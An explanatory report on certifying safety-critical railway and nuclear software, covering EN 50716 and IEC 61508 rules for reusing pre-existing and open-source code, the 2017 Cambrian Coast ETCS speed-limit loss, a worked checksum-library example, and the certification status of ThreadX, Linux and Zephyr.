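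If another assessor has already reported on the software, the new assessor does not have to repeat that assessment but must check that it confirmed at least the required SIL and that the software is fit for its new use and environment.

**Techniques.** Tables in an annex rank techniques for each level as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. They cover subjects such as software architecture, coding standards, programming languages, static analysis and test coverage. A team that omits a highly recommended technique must record why its alternative is suitable, unless it uses a combination that the table already approves. It may also use an unlisted technique if it justifies the choice.

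The assessor then has to judge whether the techniques suit the software, whether the team applied them properly, and how much of the code they covered. This is the hardest part of the assessment to standardise. Two teams can both tick "static analysis" even if one investigated every warning and the other switched most of them off.

Open-source code that nobody developed under these rules enters a project through clause 7.3.4.7, on pre-existing software.

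### Software built to the older standards

OVE's *Bahnanwendungen* (2024), the Austrian edition of EN 50716, allowed the use of EN 50128 and EN 50657 until 30 October 2026, the deadline for their withdrawal. New projects now use EN 50716, which CENELEC is already preparing to amend.

CENELEC did not intend EN 50716 to apply retrospectively, so the change does not make existing software unlawful or require all of it to be reassessed. The standard applies in full to an existing system only after a major modification. After a minor modification, only the clause on software maintenance applies.

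In new projects, suppliers can also reuse software they developed to any version of the old standards. CENELEC writes that such software "may be considered as compliant", and the requirements for pre-existing software do not apply to it. A signalling company can therefore use a module it wrote under EN 50128 in 2005 in a new interlocking in 2027, but it has to show that the module followed the old standard and suits the new system. An open-source library of the same age, however reliable, has to meet the requirements for pre-existing software unless its developers followed one of those standards.

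"Any version" includes the 2001 edition, which applied when engineers designed the Cambrian signalling system discussed below. The exemption keeps old investments usable, but compliance with EN 50716 therefore does not always indicate recent practice.

### Who signs what

*Directive (EU) 2016/797* (European Parliament and Council, 2016) sets the legal framework for trackside signalling, alongside technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), EU regulations that set common requirements for each part of the railway. Several bodies check a project before the national authority decides whether to authorise it.

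| Who | What they sign | What they do not check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety assessor | A report on the safety case or, under EN 50716, on the software | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Notified body | A certificate that the equipment meets the TSI | National rules, and equipment the TSI does not cover |
| Designated body | A certificate that the project meets the remaining national rules | Compliance with the TSI |
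| Assessment body under Regulation 402/2013 | A report on how the proposer managed the risks, and on the results | Every line of design and code |
| EU Agency for Railways (ERA) | Approval of the planned trackside ETCS solution before the call for tenders | The finished software, since nobody has yet chosen a supplier |
| National safety authority | The authorisation to place the installation in service | The technical details again, if others have properly covered them |

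One company can hold several of these roles if it has the right accreditation or recognition, which saves effort but makes it easier to confuse their scopes. Anyone told that "the assessor has approved it" needs to know which assessor approved it and against which requirements.

The organisation seeking authorisation also makes two written declarations. As proposer, it declares that it has controlled all the hazards it identified. As applicant, it signs the "EC" declaration of verification, which states that the installation meets the relevant EU law. None of the bodies in the table takes over this responsibility.

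The national authority verifies the "completeness, relevance and consistency" of the file and checks that trackside ETCS equipment complies with ERA's decision. These are mainly checks on the evidence. Vehicles have a separate process. ERA authorises those that will run in several member states. If a vehicle will run in only one, the applicant can choose ERA or the national authority.

The European Parliament and Council also bar member states from requiring checks already carried out for the EC declaration, so that a product doesn't go through the same examination in every country. This makes sense for a radio block centre sold across Europe, but it makes a mistake about what the first body examined more serious, because later bodies may never look at that part.

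### The American rules

In the United States, one federal agency, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), decides on authorisation. Its signalling rules are in Part 236 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Subpart H covers processor-based signal and train control systems in general, and Subpart I covers positive train control (PTC), which automatically stops trains to prevent certain collisions and derailments and to protect track workers.

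Under Subpart H, a railroad writes a safety plan for each product that covers its hazards, risk assessment, and verification and validation. The railroad must show with a high degree of confidence that the product will not increase the risk of its operations. ETCS, by contrast, has the same hourly limit whatever equipment it replaces. A comparison with the previous system is easier to make, but it sets a lower standard for lines whose old signalling was poor.

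Under Subpart I, a railroad must submit a safety plan to obtain FRA certification for its PTC system before putting it into service. If the system is added to existing signalling and is not designed to fail safely, the plan must show that the system reduces the risk of the accidents it is meant to prevent by at least 80 per cent.

The FRA can require an independent third party to assess the supplier's verification and validation. One factor in its decision is whether an earlier assessment was good enough. For PTC, the third party must be technically competent and independent of the supplier, and the railroad or a railroad association pays it. The American rule is stricter about independence than EN 50716, which always requires an assessor from SIL 1 upwards but lets that person work for the supplier.

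A supplier can use much of the same evidence on both continents, because an appendix to Part 236 recognises EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, among other standards, as acceptable for parts of the safety analysis.

### How the Cambrian line lost its speed limits

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury in England to the Welsh coast, have used a pilot installation of ETCS Level 2 without lineside signals since 2011. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the system lost seven temporary speed limits in October 2017, all of which protected people at level crossings. A train ran at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, but nobody was hurt. If a train comes into view 200 metres from a crossing, a person has 24 seconds to get clear when the train is travelling at 30 km/h and nine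 seconds when it is travelling at 80 km/h.

Signallers entered temporary limits at a terminal in a subsystem called GEST. The GEST server sent them to the radio block centre, which kept them in volatile memory, so a restart erased them. The radio block centre restarted itself as a precaution when it encountered a situation its programmers had not foreseen, and in 2017 it was doing so 10 to 12 times a year. GEST was supposed to send the limits again after each restart.

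The specification for ETCS required SIL 4, but GEST was designed only to SIL 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi STS, added a human check to compensate. After a restart, a signaller compared the limits on the GEST screen with a printed list, then clicked a button to let trains run again. The check was useful only if the screen showed the limits held by the radio block centre.

Three parts of the GEST server program, called threads, ran side by side. One exchanged messages with the terminal and another with the radio block centre. The third, the Operation thread, carried data between the other two and compared what the signallers had entered with what the radio block centre reported.

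The Operation thread stopped sometime before the restart on 19 October. Nothing monitored that thread, and the alarms for a broken connection did not go off because the other two threads kept exchanging messages with outside systems every half second.

When the radio block centre restarted shortly after 23:00, it received no speed limits. The terminal received new data only when something changed, so it kept displaying the old limits with green flags, which indicated that they were in force. The server also activated the unlock button by mistake. The signallers therefore had every indication that it was safe to resume service.

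The next morning, three trains crossed the affected section and their drivers reported nothing. The driver of the fourth passed one of the restricted sections and then reported a fault with the information on the cab display. A technician then found that no train was receiving the limits.

RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the Operation thread. GEST stored each limit as two records in different formats with the same identity, one giving its position in kilometres and the other its distance from transponders in the track. When a server restarted, the thread matched the two records. In Hitachi's laboratory, the thread stopped if it could not find a matching pair, and an "unknown exception" message appeared briefly on a support screen in the equipment room, where signallers do not work.

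Nobody can confirm this explanation, because staff deleted the database while trying to restore the service. RAIB found no other failure that fitted the evidence, and its findings about the design do not depend on what stopped the thread.

RAIB criticised the GEST code that used the database, because the code neither checked the data for corruption nor dealt safely with the resulting error. RAIB did not blame the database software, which was a commercial product. The weakness lay in how Ansaldo STS used that product, so a review of the database's source code, had it been open, would not have found it.

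### What the checks missed

Three system requirements, translated from French, called for a display that always showed the limits in force. None of them included the most important condition, that the data for the display had to take a different path from the data for the upload. One of the three also had no counterpart in the software specification. Engineers in France wrote that specification for colleagues in Spain, who developed the program. RAIB considers it probable that the team in Spain did not know separate paths were necessary.

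The hazard analysis required the displayed data to match what the radio block centre had sent, but it did not identify that a single thread served both the upload and the display. The validation test for this requirement, number 27, could not show that GEST met it. Ansaldo STS also could not produce any documented analysis of the effects of one thread failing.

GEST also had no generic product safety case. The Cambrian project relied on the version Ansaldo STS was developing for a high-speed line in eastern France, and analysed how the two differed. The safety report stated that the French product met its safety requirements, but did not mention that the French design was unfinished. For operational reasons, the French project later moved temporary limits to non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents through a restart. This happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo STS did not make the same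 change on the Cambrian line, because it believed the signallers' check was sufficient.

The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed part of the problem and raised a finding in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS replied that its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and supplied SNCF's comments on a document about the whole French system. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted these comments as proof of an independent assessment and closed the finding. If it had left the finding open, the review panel at Network Rail, which owns the line, would have seen more clearly that the project had departed from the normal process.

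Network Rail countersigned the GEST safety report and reviewed the specifications, but did not notice the missing requirement. RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to review them rigorously. Its expert review groups and the independent assessor had no instructions to examine the GEST specifications critically.

The notified body did not have to assess in detail how GEST worked, because GEST was outside the part of ETCS that the TSI covers. The notified body could therefore correctly certify the radio block centre without anyone establishing whether the data in it would be complete.

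The failure does not show that following the standards is useless. RAIB thinks a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the design error, and EN 50129 already required engineers to look for single points of failure. But the standards did not make up for a missing requirement that several sets of reviewers overlooked.

### What changed afterwards

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Hitachi STS to review how it identifies and checks software safety requirements, and to replace the procedures for restoring speed limits with a SIL 4 technical solution. It asked Network Rail to introduce a mandatory procedure for its role as client and, with the wider industry, to collect and share lessons from software failures. It also asked both companies to make sure that staff save the relevant data after any future failure.

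The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail safety regulator, followed up RAIB's report in three letters. ORR (2020) recorded the review at Hitachi STS as implemented, and ORR (2021) did the same for the rules on saving data. Stewart (2023) closed the recommendation about the client's role after the industry body RSSB issued a new standard, RIS-0745-CCS. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow that standard or an equivalent. The standard mostly collects existing good practice, so its effect depends on whether clients have people who can apply it.

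The technical solution took longer. Until it was ready, staff had to check after every restart that the radio block centre had received the limits, first by running a test train and later with a separate data logger. Stewart (2024) reports that the new system, in use since May 2022, stores the limits in non-volatile memory, and that tests showed it had eliminated the 2017 failure.

According to Stewart, those tests contributed little to the case for the software's integrity, because conventional testing cannot guarantee that software works. The case rests on compliance with EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, which a certification body assessed and a review panel examined. The original system had relied on earlier editions of the same standards, so the change in design is a stronger reason for confidence. The limits no longer have to be preserved through an automatic reload that a signaller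 then checks on a screen.

RAIB also said that independent assessors should take extra care when a safety justification relies on earlier use in a project that did not follow EN 50126, and should check that the earlier application was comparable. They need to understand what another body examined, and how thoroughly, before accepting its conclusions. An assessor who receives an open-source component with somebody else's certificate has to make the same checks.

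## Rules for reusing existing software, including open source

Safety projects usually treat a library from a public website as pre-existing software. IEC 61508, EN 50716 and the nuclear regulators' common position each have rules for such software. None bars code because of its licence, but they differ in how far new evidence may replace a missing development history.

### Three routes in IEC 61508

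Clause 7.4.2.12 of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, applies when existing software will perform all or part of a safety function. The project must provide a safety manual for the software and follow one of three routes. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, describes them in this way:

- Route 1S is for software whose developers followed IEC 61508 at the required SIL.
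- Route 2S is for software that is "proven in use", meaning that records of its operation support the claim.
- Route 3S is for software developed outside the standard, which assessors examine after the fact under clause 7.4.2.13.

Few open-source projects can use Route 1S, and Route 2S is becoming narrower. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits Route 2S to SIL 1 and SIL 2 and sets new conditions for using it. IEC wants these conditions to replace the 2010 text, which refers software engineers to criteria in a part of the standard that excludes software. Mc Guire (2007), in *Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context*, had already argued that operating hours alone could not justify Linux even at SIL 1. An open-source library meant for SIL 4 therefore normally has to take Route 3S.

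A project can also combine routes. Suppose version 1 of a library has years of good operating records, but the project needs version 2. Under the 61508 Association's guide, the project could use Route 2S for version 1, Route 3S for the changes between the versions, and Route 1S for any later changes it makes itself.

Codethink, a software company that has published its own method for collecting the evidence, lists what a project must provide under Route 3S:

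- the safety requirements for the software in its new use;
- a justification for using it;
- its design;
- its integration with the hardware;
- its verification and validation;
- any interference from functions that the safety function does not use;
- the credible ways in which it could fail, and the protection against them;
- its configuration and the environment in which it runs;
- the assumptions on which its use depends.

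Route 3S requires much the same work as developing new safety software, but it allows the project to write the requirements and the design description years after somebody else wrote the code.

The safety manual contains the results for the integrators, the engineers who build the software into a larger system. It lists the software's exact version, its known faults, the hardware and software it needs, and the rules integrators must follow. If the software comes as source code, the manual must also explain how to build it and list the versions of the compiler and similar tools. The 61508 Association adds that a safety-related system cannot use software if there is no evidence to support its assessment.

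### The railway clauses

Under CENELEC's standard EN 50716, projects may use pre-existing software if they meet clause 7.3.4.7, on software architecture, and clause 6.5.4.16, on traceability. EN 50128:2011 used the same clause numbers. The account below follows the 2011 text, so a new project has to check it against EN 50716.

Under clause 7.3.4.7, a project at any integrity level must document what the pre-existing software has to do, the assumptions made about its environment and how it connects to the rest of the program. The pre-existing software also needs a description of its functions and limits for the integrator. The validator must include the pre-existing software when validating the whole program.

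At SIL 3 and SIL 4, engineers must also analyse how the pre-existing software could fail and how each failure would affect the whole program, however good the software's reputation. They then need a strategy for detecting those failures and protecting the system from them, and they must verify that the protection works.

Engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to the code as they work. For pre-existing software, clause 6.5.4.16 allows them to establish these links after the code exists, as long as they do so before verification and validation. They must also show that these checks are as effective as they would have been with traceability from the start.

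Neither clause requires the original development records for acceptance. But a library that passes a Route 3S assessment is still subject to these clauses, because CENELEC's exemption covers software developed to EN 50128 or EN 50657 and does not mention IEC 61508.

### The nuclear common position

Chapter 1.4 of the common position covers components such as operating-system services, device drivers and mathematical libraries. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts that reusing them can save work and does not want licensees to have to re-engineer them completely. But it warns that the safety case will often be harder to make than for new software. An earlier assessment in another industry helps but is not sufficient.

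Reused software in a safety system must go through the same analysis and review as new code. This rule expressly covers the finished product, not the process that produced it. If the specification is missing, or if an analysis needs undocumented design details, engineers must reverse-engineer the code to recover a full specification and as much of the design as the assessment needs.

A specification reverse-engineered from code describes what the code does, including its mistakes, so the code will pass a comparison with it. Comparing the specification with what the plant needs can reveal those mistakes. The Task Force therefore requires evidence that the component's specification complies with the system's safety requirements.

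Before accepting the component, the licensee must also:

- verify that its functions meet the system's requirements;
- verify that nobody can trigger unneeded functions, for example through a wrong input, in a way that harms the needed ones;
- check that leaving a function unused does no harm, since it might have provided useful diagnostics;
- analyse the design against the applicable standards, such as IEC 60880;
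- test the functions it intends to use.

The licensee must identify the component's exact version and take practicable steps to ensure nobody passes off changed software under an old version number. It must also show that other software can reach the component only through identified and validated interfaces.

Two further requirements concern the development process. The component's developers must have followed good software engineering practice and quality-assurance standards suitable for its intended use, and its maintainers must continue to do so. The licensee must also have enough information to judge the development process and any earlier assessment. Reverse engineering cannot satisfy either requirement, because code contains little information about how people reviewed and tested it.

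### The three sets of rules compared

| | IEC 61508, Route 3S | EN 50716, following the 2011 text | Nuclear common position, chapter 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Safety requirements for the new use | Requirements, assumptions and interfaces | Clear specification that complies with the system's safety requirements |
| Source access | Needed in practice to examine the design and code | No explicit demand | Explicit demand if anyone modifies the software; needed in practice for a safety system |
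| Design evidence | Design description, which the project may write afterwards | Description for the integrator; traceability may follow the code | Reverse engineering where documents are missing |
| Unused functions | Evidence that they do not interfere | No separate rule in these two clauses | Proof that they cannot do harm, and that leaving them unused is safe |
| Failure analysis | Credible failures and protection against them | At SIL 3 and 4, analysis, detection and protection | Side effects and failures at the interfaces |
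| Version identity | Configuration and runtime environment | General configuration-management rules | Exact version, with steps against disguised changes |
| Process evidence | New evidence may replace it | Not a condition of acceptance | Good practice, with enough information to judge it |

For open-source code, the last row matters most. A project can fill gaps in the other rows if it has the source code, competent people and enough money.

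### A checksum library as an example

Suppose a supplier wants to use an open-source library of about 300 lines that calculates 32-bit checksums. A checksum is a short number that a computer derives from a message and sends with it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two results differ. This library uses a cyclic redundancy check, which treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder as the checksum.

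In a SIL 4 interlocking, the checksum would protect messages from trackside equipment about which track sections are occupied. In a category A reactor trip system, it would protect the partial triggers that the four divisions send one another.

The project first needs a specification, and the library's developers cannot supply all of it. If interference scrambles a message at random, the chance that the result still matches its checksum is one in 2³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With one scrambled message an hour, the interlocking would accept a wrong one about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times an hour. With 100 an hour, the rate would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is outside the SIL 4 range even before counting other causes of failure. Only the signalling project team knows how noisy its link is and what other checks the messages will pass through.

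The failure analysis also depends on how the software is used. Some versions of this calculation produce a checksum of zero for an all-zero message, so if a broken communication chip delivers only zeros, the receiver accepts them as a valid message. This is harmless if no valid message can be all zeros and the software checks for that, but dangerous if a zero means "track clear".

A coding mistake can stay hidden for a long time. For example, the library's check might skip the last byte of every message with an odd number of bytes. Because the sender and the receiver use the same library, their results match, and trains could run normally for years. If interference then changed the last byte of such a message from "occupied" to "clear", the check would still pass.

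The project could assemble its evidence as follows:

| Evidence | What the public repository usually supplies | What the project can add | What nobody can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A short description of the functions | A specification for the planned use | The authors' intentions where they left no record |
| Design | Source code and comments | A design description, with links from requirements to code | The reasons for choices that nobody explained |
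| Reviews | Public comments on some changes | A new review by independent people | What a review before release would have found |
| Tests | Test programs and perhaps some results | Missing cases, coverage measurements and tests on the real hardware | Unrecorded results from the time of development |
| Faults | Public error reports | An analysis of how each fault affects the planned use | Faults that users noticed but never reported |
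| People | Names or pseudonyms | Qualified reviewers and testers | Reliable proof of how competent each author was at the time |
| Versions | A dated history of changes | One frozen version, with its compiler and settings | Nothing, if the history is complete |

Assessors can sometimes learn more from a public change history than from a commercial supplier. Under a checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), they should look for requirements that went through many versions, because repeated rewriting can point to a problem. Anyone can look for the same pattern in the change history of an open-source library. But assessors also expect a reviewed and approved software safety requirements specification with a revision number, and at SIL 4 they expect the developers to have specified the safety function mathematically. A typical checksum library comes with neither of these specifications.

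Because the library is small, engineers can examine its finished code unusually thoroughly. Each step combines a 32-bit remainder with the next 8-bit byte, which gives 2⁴⁰ possible cases, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million tests a second, a computer can try them all in less than two weeks. If every step is right and the program processes each byte once and in the correct order, the checksum is right for a message of any length. The skipped byte breaks the second condition, so reviewers would need to check the loop that runs through the message especially carefully.

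The engineers would still have to examine the compiled program on the real hardware and deal with the rest of the library, which might offer other checksum lengths or choose a faster method when it detects a certain processor. Removing the unused functions is often the simplest solution, but the project then has to maintain its own modified version.

The railway rules give the supplier a practical way to get the library accepted for use in the interlocking. The supplier must write the requirements, trace them to the code, test the library, analyse its failures and have a way to detect those failures in service. At start-up, for instance, the interlocking could feed the library a set of correct and deliberately corrupted messages, which would catch the skipped byte if some of them had an odd length. A second checksum routine, written by different people, would catch more, but a supplier that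 writes this routine itself does much of the work it hoped to avoid by reusing the library.

For the reactor, assessors would examine the library as if it were new, and the failure analysis would have to cover all four divisions together. A fault that made every division reject valid messages could leave the voting computers without any partial triggers. The design of the vote determines whether they would then trip the reactor or keep waiting for messages.

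The licensee would also have to show that the library's developers followed good practice. Recorded reviews, controlled releases and a maintained set of tests provide some evidence of this. If one person uploaded the finished code without any history, the licensee has almost no such evidence, even if the exhaustive test finds no errors.

Writing a new checksum routine would therefore probably be easier for category A than reusing an existing one. At the Sizewell B rate of 400 lines per person per year, fully examining 300 lines would take one person about nine months whether the code was old or new, so reuse would save only the time spent writing the code.

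Reusing a larger component saves more, but assessing it also takes more work. Mc Guire estimated that a version of the Linux kernel for ordinary PC processors had about 175,000 lines of code. At the Sizewell B rate, examining them would take more than 400 person-years, and reconstructing a complete specification would be another large project.

### Should assessors treat open-source code like proprietary code?

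In December 2010, Jürgen Weber, Michael Horst and Norbert Schäfer completed an assessor's report on open-source software in ETCS on-board equipment. The German railway company Deutsche Bahn had commissioned it from the engineering firm AEbt. According to Pokam and Schäfer's summary, the assessors concluded that open-source software should be treated just like proprietary software with regard to safety integrity. They even recommended it for some safety applications, because independent programmers would find mistakes and deliberate backdoors early.

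Schäfer co-wrote both the report and this summary, so the summary is not independent support for the conclusion. It also gives no figures for how early outsiders find faults. openETCS, a project to write open-source train-control software, later engaged Schäfer as one of its two independent assessors. Neither the shared authorship nor this later role makes the conclusion wrong.

EN 50128 placed open-source and commercial software in the same class, and neither Route 3S nor the nuclear chapter has a separate rule for open licences. In 2007, Mc Guire, then safety coordinator at an organisation that promotes open-source software in industry, similarly described open-source software as a special case of off-the-shelf software. He wrote that a safety project should manage it "just like any other component".

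But the rules do not treat all proprietary software alike. CENELEC's exemption covers a signalling company's own EN 50128 modules but not a commercial database. Most open-source code is in the same position as the database. Even under equal treatment, it therefore faces the same obstacles as commercial software from outside the safety industry and cannot replace a signalling company's own code on equal terms.

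The recommendation about independent programmers has less support in the rules. An assessor can give credit for a recorded review of a particular version, but not for the possibility that somebody read it. Popular projects may attract many expert readers, but a small checksum library may have none. Rebstadt, Schumacher and Hetze, from two Deutsche Bahn companies and the software company Red Hat, write in *Einsatz von Open-Source-Software im Eisenbahnsektor* (2026) that the benefits of open code depend on a sufficiently large community. They assign the overall safety case to the integrator, not to that community.

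### Can anyone rebuild a missing development process?

The main objection to reusing such code is that nobody can reconstruct a missing development process from the finished product. An engineer can write a specification today, but the original programmers worked without it. A new review may find remaining faults, but it cannot show how carefully the programmers dealt with the faults they found during development. Assessors need evidence of that care because they use the quality of the process as a reason to trust the code in cases that nobody tested.

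The objection is correct about the past. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software similarly says that a licensee may be unable to show that existing software meets every requirement for new software, because the software's developers were not trying to meet all of them.

Such software may still be acceptable. IEC 61508 includes Route 3S because some useful software was developed by a process that did not comply with the standard. Under this route, the assessor judges the evidence that the project can still produce. The railway clauses likewise allow traceability to be established after development and, at SIL 3 and 4, add protection against failures that the evidence may have missed. Rejecting an open-source library solely because its developers did not follow EN 50128 is therefore stricter than CENELEC's own rules.

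The objection is much stronger in the nuclear case, where reverse engineering supplements the process requirements rather than replacing them. The Task Force requires the licensee to analyse the design against IEC 60880 and show that the original developers followed practices suitable for the intended use, though they need not have followed the standard to the letter. For category A, however, the practices that count as suitable are demanding, and few volunteer projects can show the phase-by-phase verification in the Task Force's example of graded requirements.

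Developers can avoid the problem if they plan for it before writing the code. In *"Open Proof" for Railway Safety Software*, a proposal written at Deutsche Bahn, Hase accepts that processes such as those in EN 50128 must apply to every part of the software, open or not. Under the proposal, only qualified "trusted developers" could change the official code, while everyone else could read it and report faults. Software developed this way from the start, in full compliance with the railway standard, would not have to meet the rules for pre-existing software when reused in later railway projects. For an existing library, the same arrangement can improve only future versions.

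## What certificates for open-source components cover

A certificate from an outside assessor can save an integrator some of the Route 3S work. How much it saves depends on what the assessor examined, which a headline such as "SIL 4" does not specify. Eclipse ThreadX is a good example. It is a real-time operating system, a small program that shares a processor among several tasks, called threads, and is meant to run each on time. Microsoft marketed it as Azure RTOS until November 2023, when it contributed the code to the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Anyone can now use ThreadX under the MIT licence.

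### Which versions of ThreadX have a certificate

SGS-TÜV Saar, a German testing and certification company, assessed ThreadX as pre-existing software. The Eclipse Foundation (2024) names the clauses it applied: Route 3S in IEC 61508-3:2010 and clause 7.3.4.7 in EN 50128:2011. The safety certificates apply only to particular versions, which Microsoft listed when it handed over the code:

| Component | Purpose | Certified version |
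|---|---|---|
| ThreadX | Runs threads on one processor core | 6.1.1 |
| ThreadX SMP | Runs threads on several cores | 6.1.3 |
| GUIX | Draws graphical displays | 6.1.7 |
| NetX Duo | Handles internet communication | 6.1.9 |
| USBX | Connects USB devices | 6.1.11 |

Stefan (2024) gives the level as SIL 4 under both IEC 61508 and EN 50128 in *threadx for functional safety applications*, a post on the project's mailing list.

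The project has since released version 6.4.1 in February 2024 and, according to the Eclipse Foundation (2026), version 6.5.1 in June 2026. Each new version needs its own certification, according to a reply that Desbiens (2024) quotes in *ThreadX*. An engineer who downloads the latest release therefore gets uncertified code. This is easy to miss because the Eclipse Foundation's *What is Eclipse ThreadX?* describes the operating system as certified to SIL 4 without naming a version.

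Even deleting code can invalidate a certificate. FileX, ThreadX's file system, was certified before Microsoft gave the code away. Ahead of that release, Microsoft removed support for exFAT, a disk format covered by its patents, and left the rest of FileX unchanged. Desbiens (2025), the ThreadX project lead, explains in *FileX Safety Certificate* that SGS-TÜV Saar decided this removal invalidated the certificate. Integrators who want to remove unused functions face a dilemma, because a trimmed component is no longer the version the assessor approved.

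### What the integrator still has to show

The certificate comes with a package of evidence. The Eclipse Foundation's *Proposal* for funding future certification lists the certificate, the safety manuals and the laboratory results. It also quotes the ThreadX manual's description of a test suite of 107 small applications, which check what the operating system does without looking at how the code does it. New Electronics reported that an earlier package, for Renesas microcontrollers, also contained the source code of the tests, integration test reports and a plan for using tools.

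The safety manual sets out the conditions of use. For an operating system, these typically specify the compiler and its settings, and make the integrator responsible for giving each thread enough memory. Members of the ThreadX Alliance, which funds the project, can buy a licence for the package, so the public code download does not include the full conditions.

An integrator can follow all of them and still build an unsafe system. Suppose a train's on-board computer runs two threads. One supervises speed and needs 40 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. The other handles messages, has the higher priority and needs 30 milliseconds in every 50. Over 100 milliseconds, the message thread takes 60, which leaves the 40 that speed supervision needs. If a later change lengthens the message thread's work to 35 milliseconds, that thread takes 70 and leaves only 30, so the speed check finishes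 late. ThreadX has worked correctly, because it is designed to run the higher-priority thread first. SGS-TÜV Saar could not have found this error, because both threads are part of the train supplier's program.

A railway supplier that wants to use ThreadX at SIL 3 or SIL 4 therefore still has to show that:

- it uses the certified version and builds it as the safety manual prescribes;
- the certificate covers the code for its particular processor, or other evidence does;
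- its program detects failures of the operating system, such as a missed deadline, and brings the train to a safe state;
- the whole program meets its requirements on the real hardware.

The Eclipse Foundation offers a separate certification service that uses the customer's hardware and can include the application code. The standard certificate presumably does not cover both, since customers would then not need this service.

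Some customers expect a certificate to cover more than it does. In July 2024, a product manager developing a SIL 3 device wrote that ThreadX's SIL 4 certificate "eliminates the need for additional certification of the operating system". According to the reply in the Eclipse Foundation's *Request for Support and Documentation for SIL4 Certified ThreadX*, the certificate applied to the 6.1.x versions and dated from Microsoft's ownership. The product manager was partly right, since an unchanged version doesn't need a full reassessment, but the device's assessor still has to examine how the device uses the operating system.

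Having the code is also of limited help if the evidence is unavailable. In August 2024, a company that makes fire detection and extinguishing equipment for railways asked about replacing its own small operating system with ThreadX. Desbiens (2024) replied that the company could buy the safety package once SGS-TÜV Saar had transferred the certificates to the Eclipse Foundation. Until then, the company could have read and tested the certified version but not bought the evidence for its safety case.

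The railway certificate also refers to EN 50128 rather than its successor, EN 50716. CENELEC's exemption for older software may not help, because SGS-TÜV Saar accepted ThreadX as pre-existing software. A new railway project therefore probably has to meet EN 50716's clause on pre-existing software itself, using the earlier assessment as evidence.

### Certified before it was open

Microsoft obtained the certificates while it owned ThreadX and controlled its development. *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026), a survey of open-source safety projects, describes this as doing the "hard thing" first. The certificates show that certified code can carry an open licence, but they are not evidence that code written by an open community can pass the same assessment.

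The next certificate will not provide much either. The Eclipse Foundation plans to certify version 6.4.1, but Desbiens (2025) writes in *Eclipse ThreadX* that this version has no technical changes from 6.4.0, the last release under Microsoft. Later versions such as 6.5.1 would be a better test, because 6.5.1 includes outside contributions that support more RISC-V processors.

Progress has been slow. Desbiens mentioned the plan for 6.4.1 in reply to a question from July 2024. *Where to get Common Criteria EAL report* (Mohideen, 2026) quotes a January 2026 message in which he made the plan the focus for 2026 and described the team as very small. In April, he wrote in *Safety certification of 6.4.x timeline* (Desbiens, 2026) that certification was still on track for 2026. Assessors charge for examining the code and the development process, and the project depends on Alliance members to pay these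 fees.

### Linux and Zephyr

Linux is harder to certify than ThreadX because it is much larger, it changes constantly, and no single company directs its thousands of contributors. Several groups have tried to build a safety argument for it. Their results range from a published method to an assessed product, and only a product certificate gives an integrator a version to use.

| Project | What it offers | Status in 2026 |
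|---|---|---|
| SIL2LinuxMP | A planned SIL 2 assessment of basic Linux components | Did not produce a certified Linux |
| ELISA | Shared methods and tools for Linux in safety systems | Active, but does not certify a Linux version |
| exida's method | A way to assess Linux up to SIL 2 | Published in March; not a product certificate |
| Trustable Software Framework | A way to organise evidence | exida has assessed the process |
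| CTRL OS | A Linux-based operating system | exida has assessed the safety argument; the product assessment continues |
| Zephyr | A small real-time operating system | In March, preparing parts of the code for Route 3S |

**SIL2LinuxMP and ELISA.** The Open Source Automation Development Lab (OSADL), an industry association, launched SIL2LinuxMP in 2012. OSADL's *SIL2LinuxMP* describes the aim as certifying the base components of a Linux system on an ordinary industrial computer board. According to OSADL, the organisers met the certification company TÜV Rheinland in July 2012. They planned to rely mainly on what OSADL calls "compliant non-compliant development". Linux developers had not followed IEC 61508, so the project would argue that the process they had used was equivalent. Much of that argument would be the same for any Linux system, so companies could share the work.

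The Linux Foundation started ELISA (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) in 2019. Its members develop methods, documents and tools that companies can use in their own safety cases. Each company still has to choose a Linux version, define its safety function and have the result assessed.

Codethink created the Trustable Software Framework, a method that the Eclipse Foundation now hosts. It groups evidence into six areas: where the software came from, how people build it, how they control changes, what it must and must not do, what the tests found, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. Developers keep written statements about these areas next to the code and link them to the supporting evidence.

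When a developer changes the build environment of CTRL OS, Codethink's Linux-based operating system, the tools list every statement linked to that environment, and the developer has to confirm that each one is still true. A safety expert signs off changes that affect safety, but could still misjudge them. This process addresses a weakness of conventional safety cases, which can go out of date as soon as the code changes.

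The certification company exida has assessed the framework as a process against IEC 61508. Codethink says an organisation using the framework must still build a compliance argument for its own product. A manufacturer could therefore follow the framework and still have its product fail assessment.

CTRL OS has its own separate assessment. In *Codethink Announces World's First Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-Based OS* (2025), exida reports that it validated Codethink's argument for using CTRL OS up to SIL 3. In 2026, however, Codethink was still completing the functional safety assessment of CTRL OS. An assessor can agree that an argument would justify SIL 3 before all the evidence for a particular release is in place.

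exida's (2026) general method covers Linux only up to SIL 2. It adapts the assessment to how open-source projects work and takes account of what distributors such as Red Hat and Codethink do to reduce the risks. The distributor matters because somebody has to select a version, test it and maintain it for years.

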